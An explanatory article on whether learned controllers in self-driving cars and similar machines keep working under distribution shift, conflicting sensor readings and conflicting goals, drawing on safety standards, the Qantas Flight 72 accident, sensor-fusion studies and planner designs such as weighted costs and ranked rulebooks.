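# Do safety-critical AI systems keep working correctly when inputs conflict or operating conditions change?

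## What does it mean for a learned controller to work correctly in operation?

A learned controller is a control system that uses a model trained on data to perceive its surroundings, choose its actions, or both. Engineers build such controllers into cars, drones, underwater vehicles and mobile robots, largely because nobody knows how to write explicit rules for tasks such as recognizing a pedestrian in a camera image. Many of these machines are safety-critical systems. The US National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) defines these as systems whose failure or malfunction can harm users, the public or the environment, or have other catastrophic consequences.

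The committee treats risk as a function of how often harm occurs and how severe it is, and counts a system as safe when its risk falls below the level that society tolerates in that setting. At the 2022 fatality risk for commercial jets, a person who flew every day would go about 25,000 years before a fatal accident. Even that risk is above zero, so a definition of "working correctly" has to allow for some errors. A workable definition is that the machine does its specified job, under its specified conditions, at a tolerable risk. Machine learning makes all three harder to state precisely.

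### The control loop

A self-driving car is waiting at a junction in light rain to turn left across oncoming traffic. Its cameras record images, its radar measures the range and speed of nearby objects, and its lidar measures distances with laser pulses. Software combines these readings, a process called sensor fusion, to estimate which objects are present, where they are, how fast they are moving, and where the car is on the map. A prediction step then estimates where each object is likely to be over the next few seconds. A planner chooses whether to wait, creep forward or turn, and a control module converts that choice into steering, throttle and braking. The car moves, the sensors record the new scene, and the cycle repeats many times a second.

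The new scene depends partly on what the car has just done. If the car creeps too far forward, it changes its view of the junction and perhaps the behaviour of the oncoming driver. A program that labels photographs doesn't affect which photograph it gets next.

Learned models can be used in almost any part of this loop. In the typical architecture described by the National Academies committee, perception alone has eight computer vision components. The fusion and mapping modules may also be learned. Developers can build the planner with conventional path-planning methods or with reinforcement learning, in which a model improves by trial and error, guided by a reward. They have the same choice for the control module.

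Replacing a conventional component with a learned one also replaces its written specification with a set of training examples. This specification is always incomplete, because no one can collect an example for every combination of camera image and lidar reading. An engineer who wants to know whether the pedestrian detector behaves as specified on a new image has no written requirement to check it against.

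### The operating domain and the intended function

Some of the missing limits come from the operating domain, the stated conditions in which a system is meant to work. The industry usually calls it the operational design domain. The road-vehicle standard ISO 21448 (International Organization for Standardization [ISO], 2022) allows these conditions to be spatial, temporal or environmental, and to include the state of the vehicle, such as its speed and the reach of its sensors. The law firm Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) lists what manufacturers are asked to describe under draft United Nations rules: geographic limits, road type and condition, speed limits, weather, lighting and other road users. The operating domain for the car at the junction might be the mapped streets of one city, at up to 60 km/h, by day or night, in rain but not snow.

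The intended function is the job the developer specified for the whole vehicle. Here, that is something like carrying passengers through those streets without a human driver and within traffic law. ISO notes that behaviour can match the specification and still differ from what a driver expects. A driver's surprise is therefore weak evidence that the car is not performing its intended function, though surprise can itself be dangerous.

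Keeping the car inside its domain is harder than the definition suggests. Satellite positioning can show whether the car is on a mapped street, but detecting that rain has turned to snow takes cameras and probably a learned classifier, which is sometimes wrong. The National Academies committee points out that the errors of any such detector affect the safety of the system. The car can therefore only approximately follow a rule to operate within its domain.

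### Broken parts and intact systems that fall short

If the car does something dangerous inside its domain, one explanation is a malfunction, such as the radar losing power or a programming error corrupting a message. ISO 26262, the older of the two main road-vehicle safety standards, covers hazards from malfunctioning electrical and electronic systems. It explicitly excludes their nominal performance, meaning how well they do their job when nothing is broken (ISO, 2018).

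ISO 21448 covers hazards that remain when every part works as built. ISO's example is an automatic emergency braking system that mistakes a road sign on a highway for a vehicle ahead and brakes. The system has a performance insufficiency, in this case limited accuracy in perception, which does no harm until a triggering condition activates it. Here, the triggering condition is the sign under the particular circumstances that lead to the mistake. A gap in the specification can have the same effect, as when the system encounters an uncommon road sign that the developers never included. ISO identifies such problems as especially relevant to machine learning.

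A braking system that confuses signs with cars could reasonably be said to have a design fault, as ISO acknowledges. ISO keeps the categories separate because ISO 26262 assumes the intended function is safe and addresses departures from it, while ISO 21448 covers whether the function, as specified and built, is good enough for the situations it will meet. The remedies also differ. A self-test can detect a dead radar, and a spare radar can replace it, but the same self-test would find nothing wrong with the braking system, and a spare copy of its software would probably misread the same sign.

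In learned components, a poor specification is harder to distinguish from poor performance because the training examples serve as the specification. If the examples contain no snow-covered signs and the system misreads one, an engineer could attribute the error to either. Engineers can still distinguish a broken part from a system that is intact but inadequate, and most of the failures that matter for learned controllers are of the second kind.

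### Distribution shift

Many insufficiencies stay hidden until the world differs from the training data. The name for that difference is distribution shift. To state it exactly, write *x* for an input, such as a camera image, and *y* for the correct answer or response. The training examples come from a joint probability distribution p(*x*, *y*), which factors in two ways:

p(*x*, *y*) = p(*x*) p(*y* | *x*) = p(*y*) p(*x* | *y*)

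Statisticians classify shifts by which factor changes.

In covariate shift, the input distribution p(*x*) changes while p(*y* | *x*) stays the same. After the first snow of winter, for example, a stop sign half covered in snow still means stop, but its image resembles few that a camera recorded in the dry months. The National Academies committee illustrates the problem with photographs of stop signs in mild and harsh conditions, and expects a system trained on the mild ones to have difficulty with the harsh ones.

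Label shift is a change in how often each situation occurs, so that p(*y*) moves while each situation looks much as it did before. Suppose a detector misses 1 percent of cars and 10 percent of cyclists. On streets where cyclists make up 2 percent of these road users, its overall miss rate is about 1.2 percent. If a new cycle route raises the share of cyclists to 30 percent, the overall miss rate rises to 3.7 percent, although the detector is the same and no single image looks unusual. Training a model to minimise its average error encourages this weakness, because errors on rare cases add little to the average. The committee reports the same pattern in medicine, when a hospital with many veterans or rural patients adopts an imaging system trained on data from a university hospital.

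Concept shift changes the right response to the same input, that is, p(*y* | *x*). For example, a car that has stopped at a red light at an empty junction may turn right in most of the United States, but in New York City it generally must wait for green. The camera images could be identical in both places, so inspecting them alone would not reveal the change. GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal to remove brackets from the ODD paragraph in section 7.3.1.3* summarises draft UN text on this case. Under that text, a manufacturer might not need to change the existing operating domain to move into a new area that fits it, but would need to amend the safety case, the documented argument that the system is acceptably safe, if the new area had different traffic laws or behaviour.

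In practice, a move from one city to another usually brings all of these changes at once. A shift can also occur within the operating domain, because the domain is a written statement while the training distribution depends on the data people happened to collect. The committee gives poor coverage of the domain as one cause of shift. Another is training on simulated scenes that differ from real ones. The committee also calls streets an open world, in which new kinds of vehicle and obstacle keep appearing inside any domain a manufacturer could write down.

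### A wrong picture, a wrong ranking or a wrong goal

The car at the junction turns left into the path of a motorcycle. At least three different failures could produce that outcome.

The car's perception software may have missed the motorcycle, so the planner made a reasonable choice for an empty road. Or the software may have detected the motorcycle, but the planner ranked its goals wrongly, giving more weight to clearing the junction for the traffic behind than to leaving a safe gap. The remaining possibility is that training produced a wrong goal, which researchers call goal misgeneralization. If the car ahead nearly always moved off at a safe moment in the training data, the controller may have learned to go when the car ahead goes. That habit would look like good driving until the car ahead took a gap large enough for only one vehicle.

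The recorded data can help tell them apart. If the motorcycle is missing from the car's list of objects, investigators should examine perception. If the list includes the motorcycle with the correct position and speed, better sensors would not have prevented the crash, and investigators must examine how the controller chose its action. The planner's written priorities may show that its goals were badly ranked. A goal that exists only in the trained parameters is harder to find. The practical way to test for one is to construct situations in which following the car ahead and turning safely require different actions.

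### Why 95 percent and one in a billion do not measure the same thing

The National Academies committee compares the error rates that machine learning researchers and safety engineers accept. Researchers consider a 5 percent error rate excellent on ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, while safety engineers expect critical subsystems to have failure rates below 10⁻⁹, or one in a billion. The committee judges this gap "essentially impossible to bridge through statistical learning alone". In *Making Machine Learning Safer in High-Stakes Settings*, Frueh (2025) quotes the committee's chair, George Pappas, making the same comparison, with 95 or 97 percent as the accuracy that satisfies machine learning researchers.

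The ImageNet error rate and the one-in-a-billion figure have different units, so their ratio is meaningless and does not show that learned models must become 50 million times better. Accuracy on ImageNet is the share of photographs in a fixed collection that a model labels correctly. The one-in-a-billion figure has its clearest definition in aviation. *AC 25.1309-1B*, guidance from the US Federal Aviation Administration, defines it as the average probability per flight hour of one particular catastrophic failure condition, taken over the operating life of every airplane of that type.

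The figure goes back to the certification of Concorde. British regulators in the 1960s put the rate of severe accidents at about one per million flight hours and attributed roughly a tenth of them to the aircraft's systems, which gave 10⁻⁷ per hour. They then assumed at most a hundred catastrophic failure conditions and divided the 10⁻⁷ equally among them, which gave 10⁻⁹ each. The FAA warns that its probability values are not goals for the accident rate. A low probability is also not enough by itself, because the rules forbid any single failure from causing a catastrophe.

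If a car's camera supplies ten images a second, a 5 percent error rate means 1,800 errors in the 36,000 images it produces each hour. Most of these errors would not cause a crash. For example, the system might fail to detect a parked van 200 metres away for a tenth of a second and then detect it again.

Salay, Czarnecki and colleagues (2021), in *The missing link*, set out what it takes to get from one kind of figure to the other. They criticise an earlier template for safety arguments that includes, as sample claims, a limit of 89 crashes per million miles and a detector that correctly identifies traffic lights in 87 percent of images, with no argument to connect them. Their own method starts from driving scenarios *S* in which a wrong action could cause a crash, and from the sequences of perception errors *M* that would lead to that action. In simplified form, the probability of a crash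 caused by perception is the sum over all such scenarios of

P(*S*) × P(*M* | *S*) × P(crash | *S*, *M*)

plus a remainder for scenarios that the analysis has missed. For the left turn, *S* is waiting to turn with a vehicle approaching, and *M* is missing or misplacing that vehicle over several images. A detector's accuracy affects mainly the middle term, and there only through whole sequences of errors.

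The risk depends heavily on whether those errors are independent. Suppose the turn becomes dangerous only if the detector misses the oncoming car in five consecutive images, and that it misses 5 percent of images. If the misses are independent, the chance is 0.05⁵, or about one in three million. If they share a cause and occur together, the chance is one in twenty. Salay and colleagues explain that errors caused by rain can be treated as independent from one image to the next, but errors caused by how the other car's surface reflects light will persist for as long as that car is in view.

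An accuracy figure is also an average over the examples in the test set. At the same webinar, which Frueh reports on, Thomas Dietterich, another member of the committee, said that safety engineers worry about the worst case, especially where a person could be hit. A detector with 97 percent accuracy could make most of its errors on pedestrians at night.

Better training is only one way to narrow this gap. The committee wants designers to assume that perception will be substantially uncertain and to build the rest of the system to handle that uncertainty. For example, the car could slow down and collect more images when it cannot identify an object.

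For road vehicles, regulators use a different standard. The first global UN regulations for fully automated driving, adopted in June 2026, require vehicles to perform at least as well as a competent human driver, according to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026). Manufacturers must support their claim to meet this standard with simulation, track tests and trials on real roads. They must also keep monitoring and reporting performance after release, when the cars will meet conditions that the tests did not include.

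## What happens when sensors disagree?

Two sensors on the same vehicle almost never report exactly the same distance to an object. A camera system estimates distance from how the object looks in the image, while a radar uses the time its echo takes to return, and both make errors. Sensor fusion is partly meant to smooth out these small differences. A sensor conflict occurs when two or more sensors give readings that cannot all be true within their stated errors. Averaging conflicting readings may give a number that doesn't match anything on the road.

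### Weighting two readings

The classical method weights each reading by the inverse of its variance (the square of its standard deviation), so that precise readings count for more. For readings *x*₁ and *x*₂ with standard deviations σ₁ and σ₂, the fused estimate is

(*x*₁/σ₁² + *x*₂/σ₂²) ÷ (1/σ₁² + 1/σ₂²)

and its standard deviation is 1 ÷ √(1/σ₁² + 1/σ₂²). As long as the errors are independent and average out to zero, no other weighted average of the two readings is more precise.

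Suppose a camera puts an obstacle 40 m ahead, with a standard deviation of 4 m, and a radar puts it at 60 m, with a standard deviation of 1 m. The radar gets sixteen times the camera's weight, and the fused estimate is 58.8 m with a standard deviation just under 1 m. That small standard deviation makes the estimate look excellent, but it doesn't reflect the 20 m disagreement between the sensors. It is calculated only from their stated errors, so it would be the same if the two readings had been identical.

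Engineers catch the problem by checking whether the gap between the readings is too large for their stated errors. The difference between two independent readings has a standard deviation of √(σ₁² + σ₂²), here 4.1 m, so the 20 m gap is 4.9 standard deviations. If the errors are normally distributed and their stated sizes are correct, a gap this large should occur about once in 800,000 pairs of readings. It is far more likely that one of the stated errors is wrong, or that the sensors measured different objects, such as a stopped car at 40 m and a sign gantry at 60 m.

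Someone has to choose the threshold for this test. At three standard deviations, about 0.27 percent of good pairs fail, so at ten pairs a second each object triggers a false alarm about every 37 seconds. A threshold of five would almost eliminate false alarms, but the 20 m gap would pass. The result depends just as much on the stated errors. If the camera's stated standard deviation were 10 m, the same gap would be only two standard deviations and would pass at either threshold.

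The stakes depend on how quickly the car can stop. At 20 m/s (72 km/h), with a delay of half a second before the brakes act and braking at 7 m/s², it needs

20 × 0.5 + 20² ÷ (2 × 7) = 38.6 m.

The car has about 20 m of slack according to the fused estimate, but only 1.4 m if the camera is right, and it covers that in less than a tenth of a second. A planner working from the fused distance might also brake more gently. Braking at 4.1 m/s² would stop the car just short of 58.8 m, but if the obstacle is at 40 m, the car would hit it at about 45 km/h.

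With only two sensors, comparing the readings can show that they conflict but not which one is wrong. One response is to use whichever reading puts the object closer. The car will then sometimes brake for objects that aren't there, as an emergency braking system does when it mistakes a road sign for a vehicle, and hard braking on a highway can cause a rear-end crash.

### Voting among three

A third sensor can break the tie. Suppose the car also has a lidar, which puts the obstacle at 41 m. The median, or middle value, of the three readings is then 41 m. If the radar reading were 600 m instead of 60 m, the median would stay the same, but the average would rise.

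The protection depends on the sensors failing independently. Suppose each of the three is wrong 1 percent of the time. If the failures are independent, at least two are wrong at once about one time in 3,400. Now suppose a tenth of each sensor's failures come from a cause that affects all three. At least two are then wrong about one time in 800, and adding more sensors of the same kind can't bring that rate below one in 1,000.

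Engineers call it a common-cause failure when one cause makes several supposedly independent parts fail together. Low sun can dazzle a camera and a lidar at the same time, and spray from a truck can coat every sensor on the front of a car. If a system uses the majority reading from three sensors and two make similar errors, it will reject the correct reading. If all three make similar errors, the system can't detect the problem by comparing them.

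### Qantas Flight 72

Aviation has used redundant sensors for decades, and one accident, which involved no machine learning, shows how a system can mishandle a conflict that it has correctly detected. On 7 October 2008, an Airbus A330 flying from Singapore to Perth as Qantas Flight 72 suddenly pitched nose-down at 37,000 feet. The movement threw almost everyone not wearing a seat belt to the ceiling and injured at least 110 of the 303 passengers and nine of the 12 crew. The Australian Transport Safety Bureau (ATSB) investigation report, *In-flight upset* (2011), explains the event in detail.

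The aircraft had three sensors for angle of attack, the angle at which the wing meets the oncoming air. If this angle becomes too large, the wing stalls. For most flight data, the control computers used the median of three values. Airbus made an exception for angle of attack because one sensor was on the left of the fuselage and the other two were close together on the right. In a sideslip, both right-hand sensors could be wrong in the same way, and the median would then come from one of them even if the left sensor was more accurate.

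To avoid this common-cause error, the computers averaged the readings from the left sensor and one of the right-hand sensors, and compared both with the median of all three. If either differed too much, the computers kept using the last good value for 1.2 seconds. If a deviation lasted more than one second, they rejected that data source for the rest of the flight.

According to the ATSB, this rule had a gap. When the 1.2-second hold ended, the computers accepted the next average without comparing it with the median. On Flight 72, one of the three units supplying air data began sending brief spikes of wildly wrong values. One spike triggered the hold, and another was present when it expired. In the simulation that reproduced the first pitch-down, the faulty value was 50.6° and the good one 2.3°, which gave an average of about 26°. The computers responded as if the aircraft were about to stall,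 and the pilots could not control its pitch for about 1.8 seconds.

The other two units worked normally throughout, so a plain median would have ignored the spikes. Airbus had duplicated the hardware extensively, but the duplicates used the same flawed algorithm. After the first pitch-down, a different control computer took over. It received the same faulty data, and the aircraft pitched down again less than three minutes later.

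Airbus's peer reviews, safety assessment and tests had not found the flaw. The ATSB knew of no other case of the failure in more than 28 million flight hours on the A330 and A340, and judged the algorithm very effective in general. Airbus redesigned the algorithm after the accident. One accident is little evidence of how often voting fails, but it shows that a system needs both a way to detect conflicts and a well-tested rule for handling them.

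### Weights inside the network

Investigators could find the flaw in the Airbus algorithm because engineers had written the rule down. In learned fusion, a neural network sets the weights itself. It first converts the data from each sensor into features, which are lists of numbers describing each location around the car. It then combines the features, often before it has identified any object. In one common design, the network calculates a score for each sensor at each location, *s*_C for the camera and *s*_L for the lidar, and converts the scores into weights. The camera's weight is

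e^(*s*_C) ÷ (e^(*s*_C) + e^(*s*_L))

and the lidar gets the rest. Scores of 2 and 0, for instance, give the camera 88 percent of the weight and the lidar 12 percent. Training adjusts the network until its scores lead to few detection errors on the training examples. Nobody states a variance for either sensor.

The advantage is that the weights can vary with the scene. *Gaussian Based Adaptive Multi-Modal 3D Semantic Occupancy Prediction* (2026) gives the example of a blank wall, where lidar is more reliable, and a distant traffic sign, where the camera is. Its proposed design can change which sensor dominates from point to point. The design also includes a learned counterpart to the consistency test, which measures how similar the camera and lidar features are and can suppress those that conflict. For example, a reflection in a mirror can appear as a real object in the camera image while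 the lidar detects empty space.

The drawback is that an engineer can no longer look up the threshold at which a disagreement counts as a conflict. The network learns its response from the conflicts in its training data, so it may respond poorly to a new kind. Another limitation is that the two weights in the weighting formula always add up to one, so they show only which sensor is better at a location. If both sensors are nearly useless there, each still gets about half the weight, unless another part of the network detects the problem.

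### How often camera and lidar find different objects

Cao, Jaber and colleagues (2026), in *Mining Cross-Modal Perception Gaps in Autonomous Driving*, measured how often camera and lidar lead to different results. They ran a camera-only detector and a lidar-only detector on nuScenes, a public dataset of drives recorded in Boston and Singapore. For each of 187,544 objects marked by human annotators, they recorded which detector found it. The table gives their results as percentages of objects.

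| | Camera only | Lidar only | Both | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All objects | 8.6 | 22.4 | 37.8 | 31.2 |
| Cars | 5.3 | 19.6 | 52.1 | 23.0 |
| Trucks | 2.9 | 24.2 | 46.5 | 26.4 |
| Pedestrians | 13.7 | 20.8 | 28.4 | 37.1 |
| Bicycles | 14.2 | 18.5 | 21.3 | 46.0 |
| Traffic cones | 16.8 | 14.3 | 30.2 | 38.7 |
| Under 10 m away | 10.4 | 13.5 | 70.9 | 5.2 |
| 10 to 30 m | 11.3 | 22.8 | 46.2 | 19.7 |
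| 30 to 50 m | 7.7 | 26.9 | 30.2 | 35.2 |
| Over 50 m | 3.8 | 18.8 | 19.1 | 58.3 |

For 31 percent of the objects, only one of the two detectors, camera or lidar, succeeded. A traffic cone was nearly six times as likely as a truck to be detected by the camera alone, probably because small objects reflect few laser pulses. Camera-only detections were most common between 10 and 30 m, where designers usually expect lidar to be the stronger sensor. The lidar detector still found more objects than the camera detector in every distance band, and its advantage was larger behind the car than in front. Cao and colleagues suggest that this is because the rear camera has a wider angle.

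The "neither" column shows that the two detectors miss the same objects more often than they would if their misses were independent. Overall, the camera detector found 46.4 percent of objects and the lidar detector found 60.2 percent. If their misses were independent, both would miss 21.3 percent of objects, but both missed 31.2 percent. Distance explains some of the excess, since faraway objects are hard for both to detect. But the excess remains within every distance band. In the nearest band, both missed 5.2 percent of objects, compared with the 2.9 percent expected if misses were independent. Other conditions can also make an object harder for both sensors to detect, such as when a parked van partly hides a pedestrian.

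These figures do not mean that a self-driving car overlooks a third of what surrounds it, because many of the objects are far away and a car gets many chances to detect an object as it approaches. The exact percentages also depend on the chosen detectors, so they are less trustworthy than the finding that a larger share of pedestrians than of cars is found only by the camera. With a much weaker camera detector, that share fell from 13.7 to 6.4 percent for pedestrians and from 5.3 to 2.6 percent for cars. Pedestrians also ranked above cars in two other driving datasets.

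The researchers then used their results to map how reliable each sensor is at each location, based on distance, direction and the density of lidar points. They added the map to four existing fusion detectors and scored them by mean average precision, a measure from 0 to 100 that rewards finding objects and penalises false detections. The largest gain was 1.3 points. The detector that already adapted its weights most effectively gained 0.1, which was not statistically significant. Another detector gained 1.1 points, but extra training alone accounted for 0.3 of that.

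The map makes fusion only slightly more accurate. More interestingly, a safety engineer can inspect it before the car drives anywhere, which is impossible with weights that exist only inside a network. But the map covers only part of the problem. Cao and colleagues counted missed objects, but not false detections or objects detected in the wrong place. They also left out weather and lighting, which vary by scene and affect the two sensors differently.

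### When one sensor goes wrong

In *Adversarial Robustness of Camera-Radar Sensor Fusion for Autonomous Driving*, Zhou, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested five models that combine camera and radar data, damaging the data from one sensor while leaving the other's alone. Two of the models detect objects and three estimate depth. The researchers applied eight kinds of blur or distortion to the front camera's images, and three kinds of error to the radar data: wrong distances, extra points and missing points.

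Camera errors degraded the models far more than radar errors did. Under the strongest vertical motion blur, the mean average precision of CRN, the better of the two object detectors, fell from 0.473 to 0.354 on a scale from 0 to 1. Another model's average depth error more than quadrupled. Removing 70 percent of the radar points lowered CRN's score only from 0.575 to 0.559, though the radar tests started from a different baseline.

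These results do not prove that cameras are more fragile than radars, because there is no common scale for comparing the severity of a blurred image with that of a missing radar point. The results may also understate the damage from camera errors. Under several kinds of blur, both object detectors' scores levelled off at about three quarters of their original values, possibly because the car's other cameras still supplied clean images.

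Zhou and colleagues attribute the imbalance to how these models use radar. Radar data are sparse, so the models rely mainly on the camera. In object detection, they commonly propose objects from the image first, then keep only the radar points that match a proposal. This filters out most false radar points, which makes the model robust to radar errors. But when blur hides a car from the camera, the model may also discard the radar echoes that could have revealed it, so the radar isn't much of a backup.

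Tian, Ding and colleagues (2025) found the opposite imbalance in Baidu Apollo, a complete driving system that combines camera and lidar data. In *Testing the Fault-Tolerance of Multi-sensor Fusion Perception in Autonomous Driving Systems*, they injected 16 kinds of camera fault and eight kinds of lidar fault, used 100 simulated scenarios for each fault, and repeated the experiment ten times. They counted a safety violation only if Apollo drove the same scenario safely without the fault. Violations included collisions, running red lights, blocking other road users and failing to reach the destination.

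Tilting the camera caused violations in an average of 0.6 of the 100 scenarios, while tilting the lidar caused them in 95. The most harmful camera fault, a broken lens, caused violations in 34.2 scenarios, while the least harmful lidar fault caused them in 51. A search algorithm deliberately looked for the most harmful version of each fault, so these results show which faults can make Apollo fail, not how often such faults would cause trouble in traffic.

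Apollo's architecture helps explain the difference. Its fusion software treats lidar as the main sensor and waits for a lidar scan before adding camera and radar data, according to *ADPerf* (Pham, Costa and colleagues, 2025). Apollo is most vulnerable to errors in lidar, just as the camera-radar models are most vulnerable to errors in the camera they rely on, and the number of sensors on a car would not show this dependence.

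To help, a second sensor must also measure the same thing as the first. When Tian and colleagues gave the camera images a yellowish tint, Apollo mistook yellow traffic lights for green and drove through. Lidar measures a traffic light's shape and position but not its colour, so the car had no backup for detecting colour. Strong light degraded the camera and lidar data together and sharply increased the number of violations.

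The researchers also tested some of the faults on a real vehicle, with cardboard boxes in place of other road users. They chose cases that had caused violations in simulation and reproduced an average of 60 to 62 percent of those with camera faults, about 80 percent of those with lidar faults, and 92 percent of those with strong light. The simulated failures therefore often occurred on the real vehicle too, but at least a third of the selected camera cases did not.

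### Late data and flickering objects

Sensors can also conflict because of timing, even when each one measures accurately. If a camera image arrives a tenth of a second late, a car approaching at a relative speed of 40 m/s is 4 m closer than it appears in the image. Pham and colleagues found that a lidar scan can itself cause delay. By altering the scans so that the software detected more objects, they increased average processing time by up to 11.5 milliseconds and the share of dropped frames by 9 percent. In Apollo, the fusion step waits for lidar, so a lidar delay also holds up the other sensors' data.

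The effect of lost data depends on what the car is doing. *FaultGene* (Yuan and Kurdahi, 2026) connected a camera-based driving system to a simulator and dropped some of its camera frames. The system ran on the kind of computer a vehicle would carry. It completed 97 percent of overtaking manoeuvres with 1 percent of frames missing, but only 55 percent with 10 percent missing. The same loss had much less effect on following another vehicle, where the success rate fell from almost 100 to 94 percent.

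Tests on recorded data can miss this kind of problem. For *Real-World Perturbation Testing of Autonomous Driving Systems*, Lambertenghi, Weil and Stocco (2026) assembled 72 ways of degrading camera or lidar data. They applied these first to recordings and then, where the computer was fast enough, to live data in a Volkswagen Passat driving itself along a city street at 20 km/h. The car used either a camera system or a lidar system, so the results concern individual sensors rather than sensor fusion.

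With one kind of noise in the lidar data, the detector still found 96 percent of the objects it had found in clean recordings, yet the car failed on the street at all three noise levels. With one form of random thinning of the data, the detector found only 74 percent, but the car completed its route. Lambertenghi and colleagues noticed that parked vehicles sometimes disappeared from the car's list of objects and reappeared a few frames later. They suspect that this flickering kept the planner from settling on a path. This fits the earlier point that the risk from perception errors depends on their pattern over time, and suggests that any fusion method judged only by its average accuracy may have the same weakness.

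Fusion that works well can create a maintenance problem. Possenti, Cianca and colleagues (2026) point out in *Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles* that it can hide a fault without identifying the faulty sensor. The car drives normally but has lost its backup, so there may be nothing to compensate for the next fault. The Airbus design had a mild version of this problem, since its computers could reject an air data source for the rest of a flight without warning the crew. Possenti and colleagues published 94 software routines that imitate sensor faults in camera, lidar and radar data, so that others can test for them.

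### The dispute over camera-only driving

One response to conflicting sensors is to use fewer kinds of sensor, as Tesla has done. In 2016 the company planned to use cameras and radar but no lidar (Fortune, 2016), and it later gave up radar too. Asterisk's *Seeing Like a Sedan* describes the Cybercab, a robotaxi Tesla was developing, as having eight cameras and neither lidar nor radar. Waymo, Tesla's main American rival, uses cameras, lidar and radar.

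Tesla's chief executive, Elon Musk, defended the choice in August 2025, writing that "Lidar and radar reduce safety due to sensor contention" and asking which sensor wins if they disagree with the cameras (Electrek, 2025). He added that Tesla had turned off the radars in its cars to make them safer. Electrek notes that Tesla engineers had reportedly tried to persuade him to keep radar. Musk also said sensor contention was why Waymo's cars couldn't drive on highways, but Futurism pointed out that Waymo had been testing on highways in Phoenix since 2024, with an employee behind the wheel.

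The argument for redundancy is that different sensors have different weaknesses. Darkness, glare and fog can prevent a camera from detecting objects while leaving radar largely unaffected, and lidar measures distance directly instead of inferring it from an image. Mathews (2025) reports in *Waymo experimenting with a generative AI frontier model* that Srikanth Thirumalai, who leads onboard engineering at Waymo, argues that lidar and radar are important for safety "under all conditions". In an exchange with Musk reported by Teslarati, Uber's chief executive, Dara Khosrowshahi, asked why not include a solid-state lidar, since one costs about $500.

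Musk was right to ask which sensor wins. The camera and radar readings in the braking example aren't enough to settle that question, and on Flight 72, resolving a disagreement badly injured more than a hundred people. Tian and colleagues' results also show that adding a sensor adds ways to fail. A misaligned lidar caused violations in scenarios that Apollo otherwise drove safely.

Removing a sensor prevents it from contradicting the others but doesn't correct their errors. If an obstacle is 40 m away and the camera puts it at 60 m, a working radar gives the car evidence that something is wrong. A camera-only car lacks that evidence and carries on. Camera-only cars can still receive conflicting inputs, because their cameras have overlapping views and successive images can give inconsistent distances. But all the cameras depend on visible light, so darkness, glare or fog could make them all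 err at once. US regulators have investigated Tesla's driver-assistance software over crashes in such low visibility.

Cao and colleagues' results also favour redundancy, since the lidar detector found about 42 percent of the objects that the camera detector missed. This evidence is limited because Tesla's software may be much better than the camera detector in the study, and the researchers did not count false detections. Musk's argument most plausibly concerns these errors, which can make a vehicle brake unnecessarily, for example when its radar reports a bridge as a stopped car.

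The camera-radar models provide the strongest evidence that adding a second sensor is not enough by itself. Blurring the camera images badly damaged their performance, even though the radar has different weaknesses. Extra sensors help when the software can use one to correct the other, and many existing designs do this poorly. This is a reason to improve the fusion software or slow the car when its sensors conflict, and to remove the radar only if engineers cannot make the combination safer than the cameras alone.

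None of these experiments shows whether they can. The most direct test would compare cars that are identical except for their sensors and the software for them, with each version of the software equally well developed. The cars would need to drive the same roads, over enough distance to count serious crashes. Comparing Waymo with Tesla wouldn't isolate the effect of the sensors, because the companies also differ in their software, maps, operating domains and use of human supervision. Tesla may have the most relevant data, because it has run radar-equipped cars with the radar on and with it off.

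## Which instruction or goal wins when they conflict?

Better sensors can't resolve every conflict a self-driving car faces, because its goals can conflict even when its information is accurate. Suppose the car comes up behind a delivery van parked in its lane. Its cameras, radar and lidar agree on where the van is, and its map correctly shows a solid line between the car and the oncoming lane. The passenger wants to get to the airport, traffic law forbids crossing the line, and the car should leave about a metre beside the van in case a door opens. Waiting delays the passenger, squeezing past inside the lane leaves too little room beside the van, and crossing the line breaks the law.

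When goals conflict, developers need a way to decide which one takes priority. A planner can add up a penalty for each goal and choose the option with the lowest total, or it can follow a fixed order in which more important rules always override less important ones. The two designs fail in different ways, and both depend on estimates from other parts of the software.

### Adding up the costs

In the first design, a function *c*ᵢ measures how badly an option *x* does on goal *i*, and a weight *w*ᵢ expresses how much that goal matters. The planner chooses the option with the lowest total:

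*J*(*x*) = *w*₁*c*₁(*x*) + *w*₂*c*₂(*x*) + … + *w*ₙ*c*ₙ(*x*)

The weights determine how the car trades one goal against another. Suppose each second of delay adds a penalty of 0.1 and crossing the solid line adds a penalty of 3. If the car predicts that the van will leave in 20 seconds, the penalty for waiting is 2, so the car waits. If it predicts that the van will stay for a minute, the penalty for waiting is 6, so the car crosses the line. Many human drivers would do much the same, and the car does it without a special rule for parked vans.

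The weakness is that any penalty can outweigh any other if it grows large enough. Several small penalties can also add up to outweigh one that none of them would outweigh alone. If the 20-second wait also adds a penalty of 1 for holding up the traffic behind and 0.5 for annoying the passenger, the total is 3.5 and the car crosses the line. A developer who compared the goals two at a time would have missed this.

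Giving the most important goals enormous weights can also make a car overreact to unlikely dangers. Suppose a collision has a penalty of one million, and the perception software puts the chance that a drifting plastic bag is a solid object at one in 100,000. That adds 10 to the penalty for driving on, the same penalty as 100 seconds of delay, so the car may brake hard for a bag. Engineers adjust the weights until the car behaves well in a large set of test scenes, so the weights are known to work only for the situations and estimates in those scenes.

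### Ranking the rules

In *Liability, Ethics, and Culture-Aware Behavior Specification using Rulebooks* (2019), Censi, Slutsky and colleagues describe rulebooks, which they used on self-driving cars at nuTonomy. A rulebook is a set of rules with priorities between them. Each rule is a function that scores how badly an outcome violates some requirement, with zero meaning full compliance.

If the ranking is complete, the planner compares options on the top rule first and moves to the next rule only when they tie. In planning tests for a Renault Zoe research car, the planner had to overtake a stationary vehicle. With clearance ranked above lane keeping, the planned path crossed the lane boundary to leave more room. With the order reversed, the path stayed in the lane and passed closer to the vehicle.

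The ranking can also be partial. Option *x* then counts as at least as good as option *y* if, for every rule on which *x* does worse, there is a higher-ranked rule on which *x* does better. Some pairs of options have no winner, and the manufacturer is free to choose between them. A regulator could therefore fix a few important priorities and leave the others open. A rule added later is certain to preserve the existing preferences only if it ranks below all the others.

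When rules are ranked in strict order, no amount of delay or discomfort can outweigh a more important rule. But the lower rules matter only when the options tie on the higher ones, and exact ties are rare when scores vary continuously. Suppose the top rule is to minimize the estimated chance of hitting someone, which is 0.00010 if the car waits behind a van and 0.00011 if it drives round it. The car will wait, whether the delay is ten seconds or an hour. Developers can treat tiny differences as ties, but choosing the threshold means trading safety against delay, which the ranking was meant to avoid.

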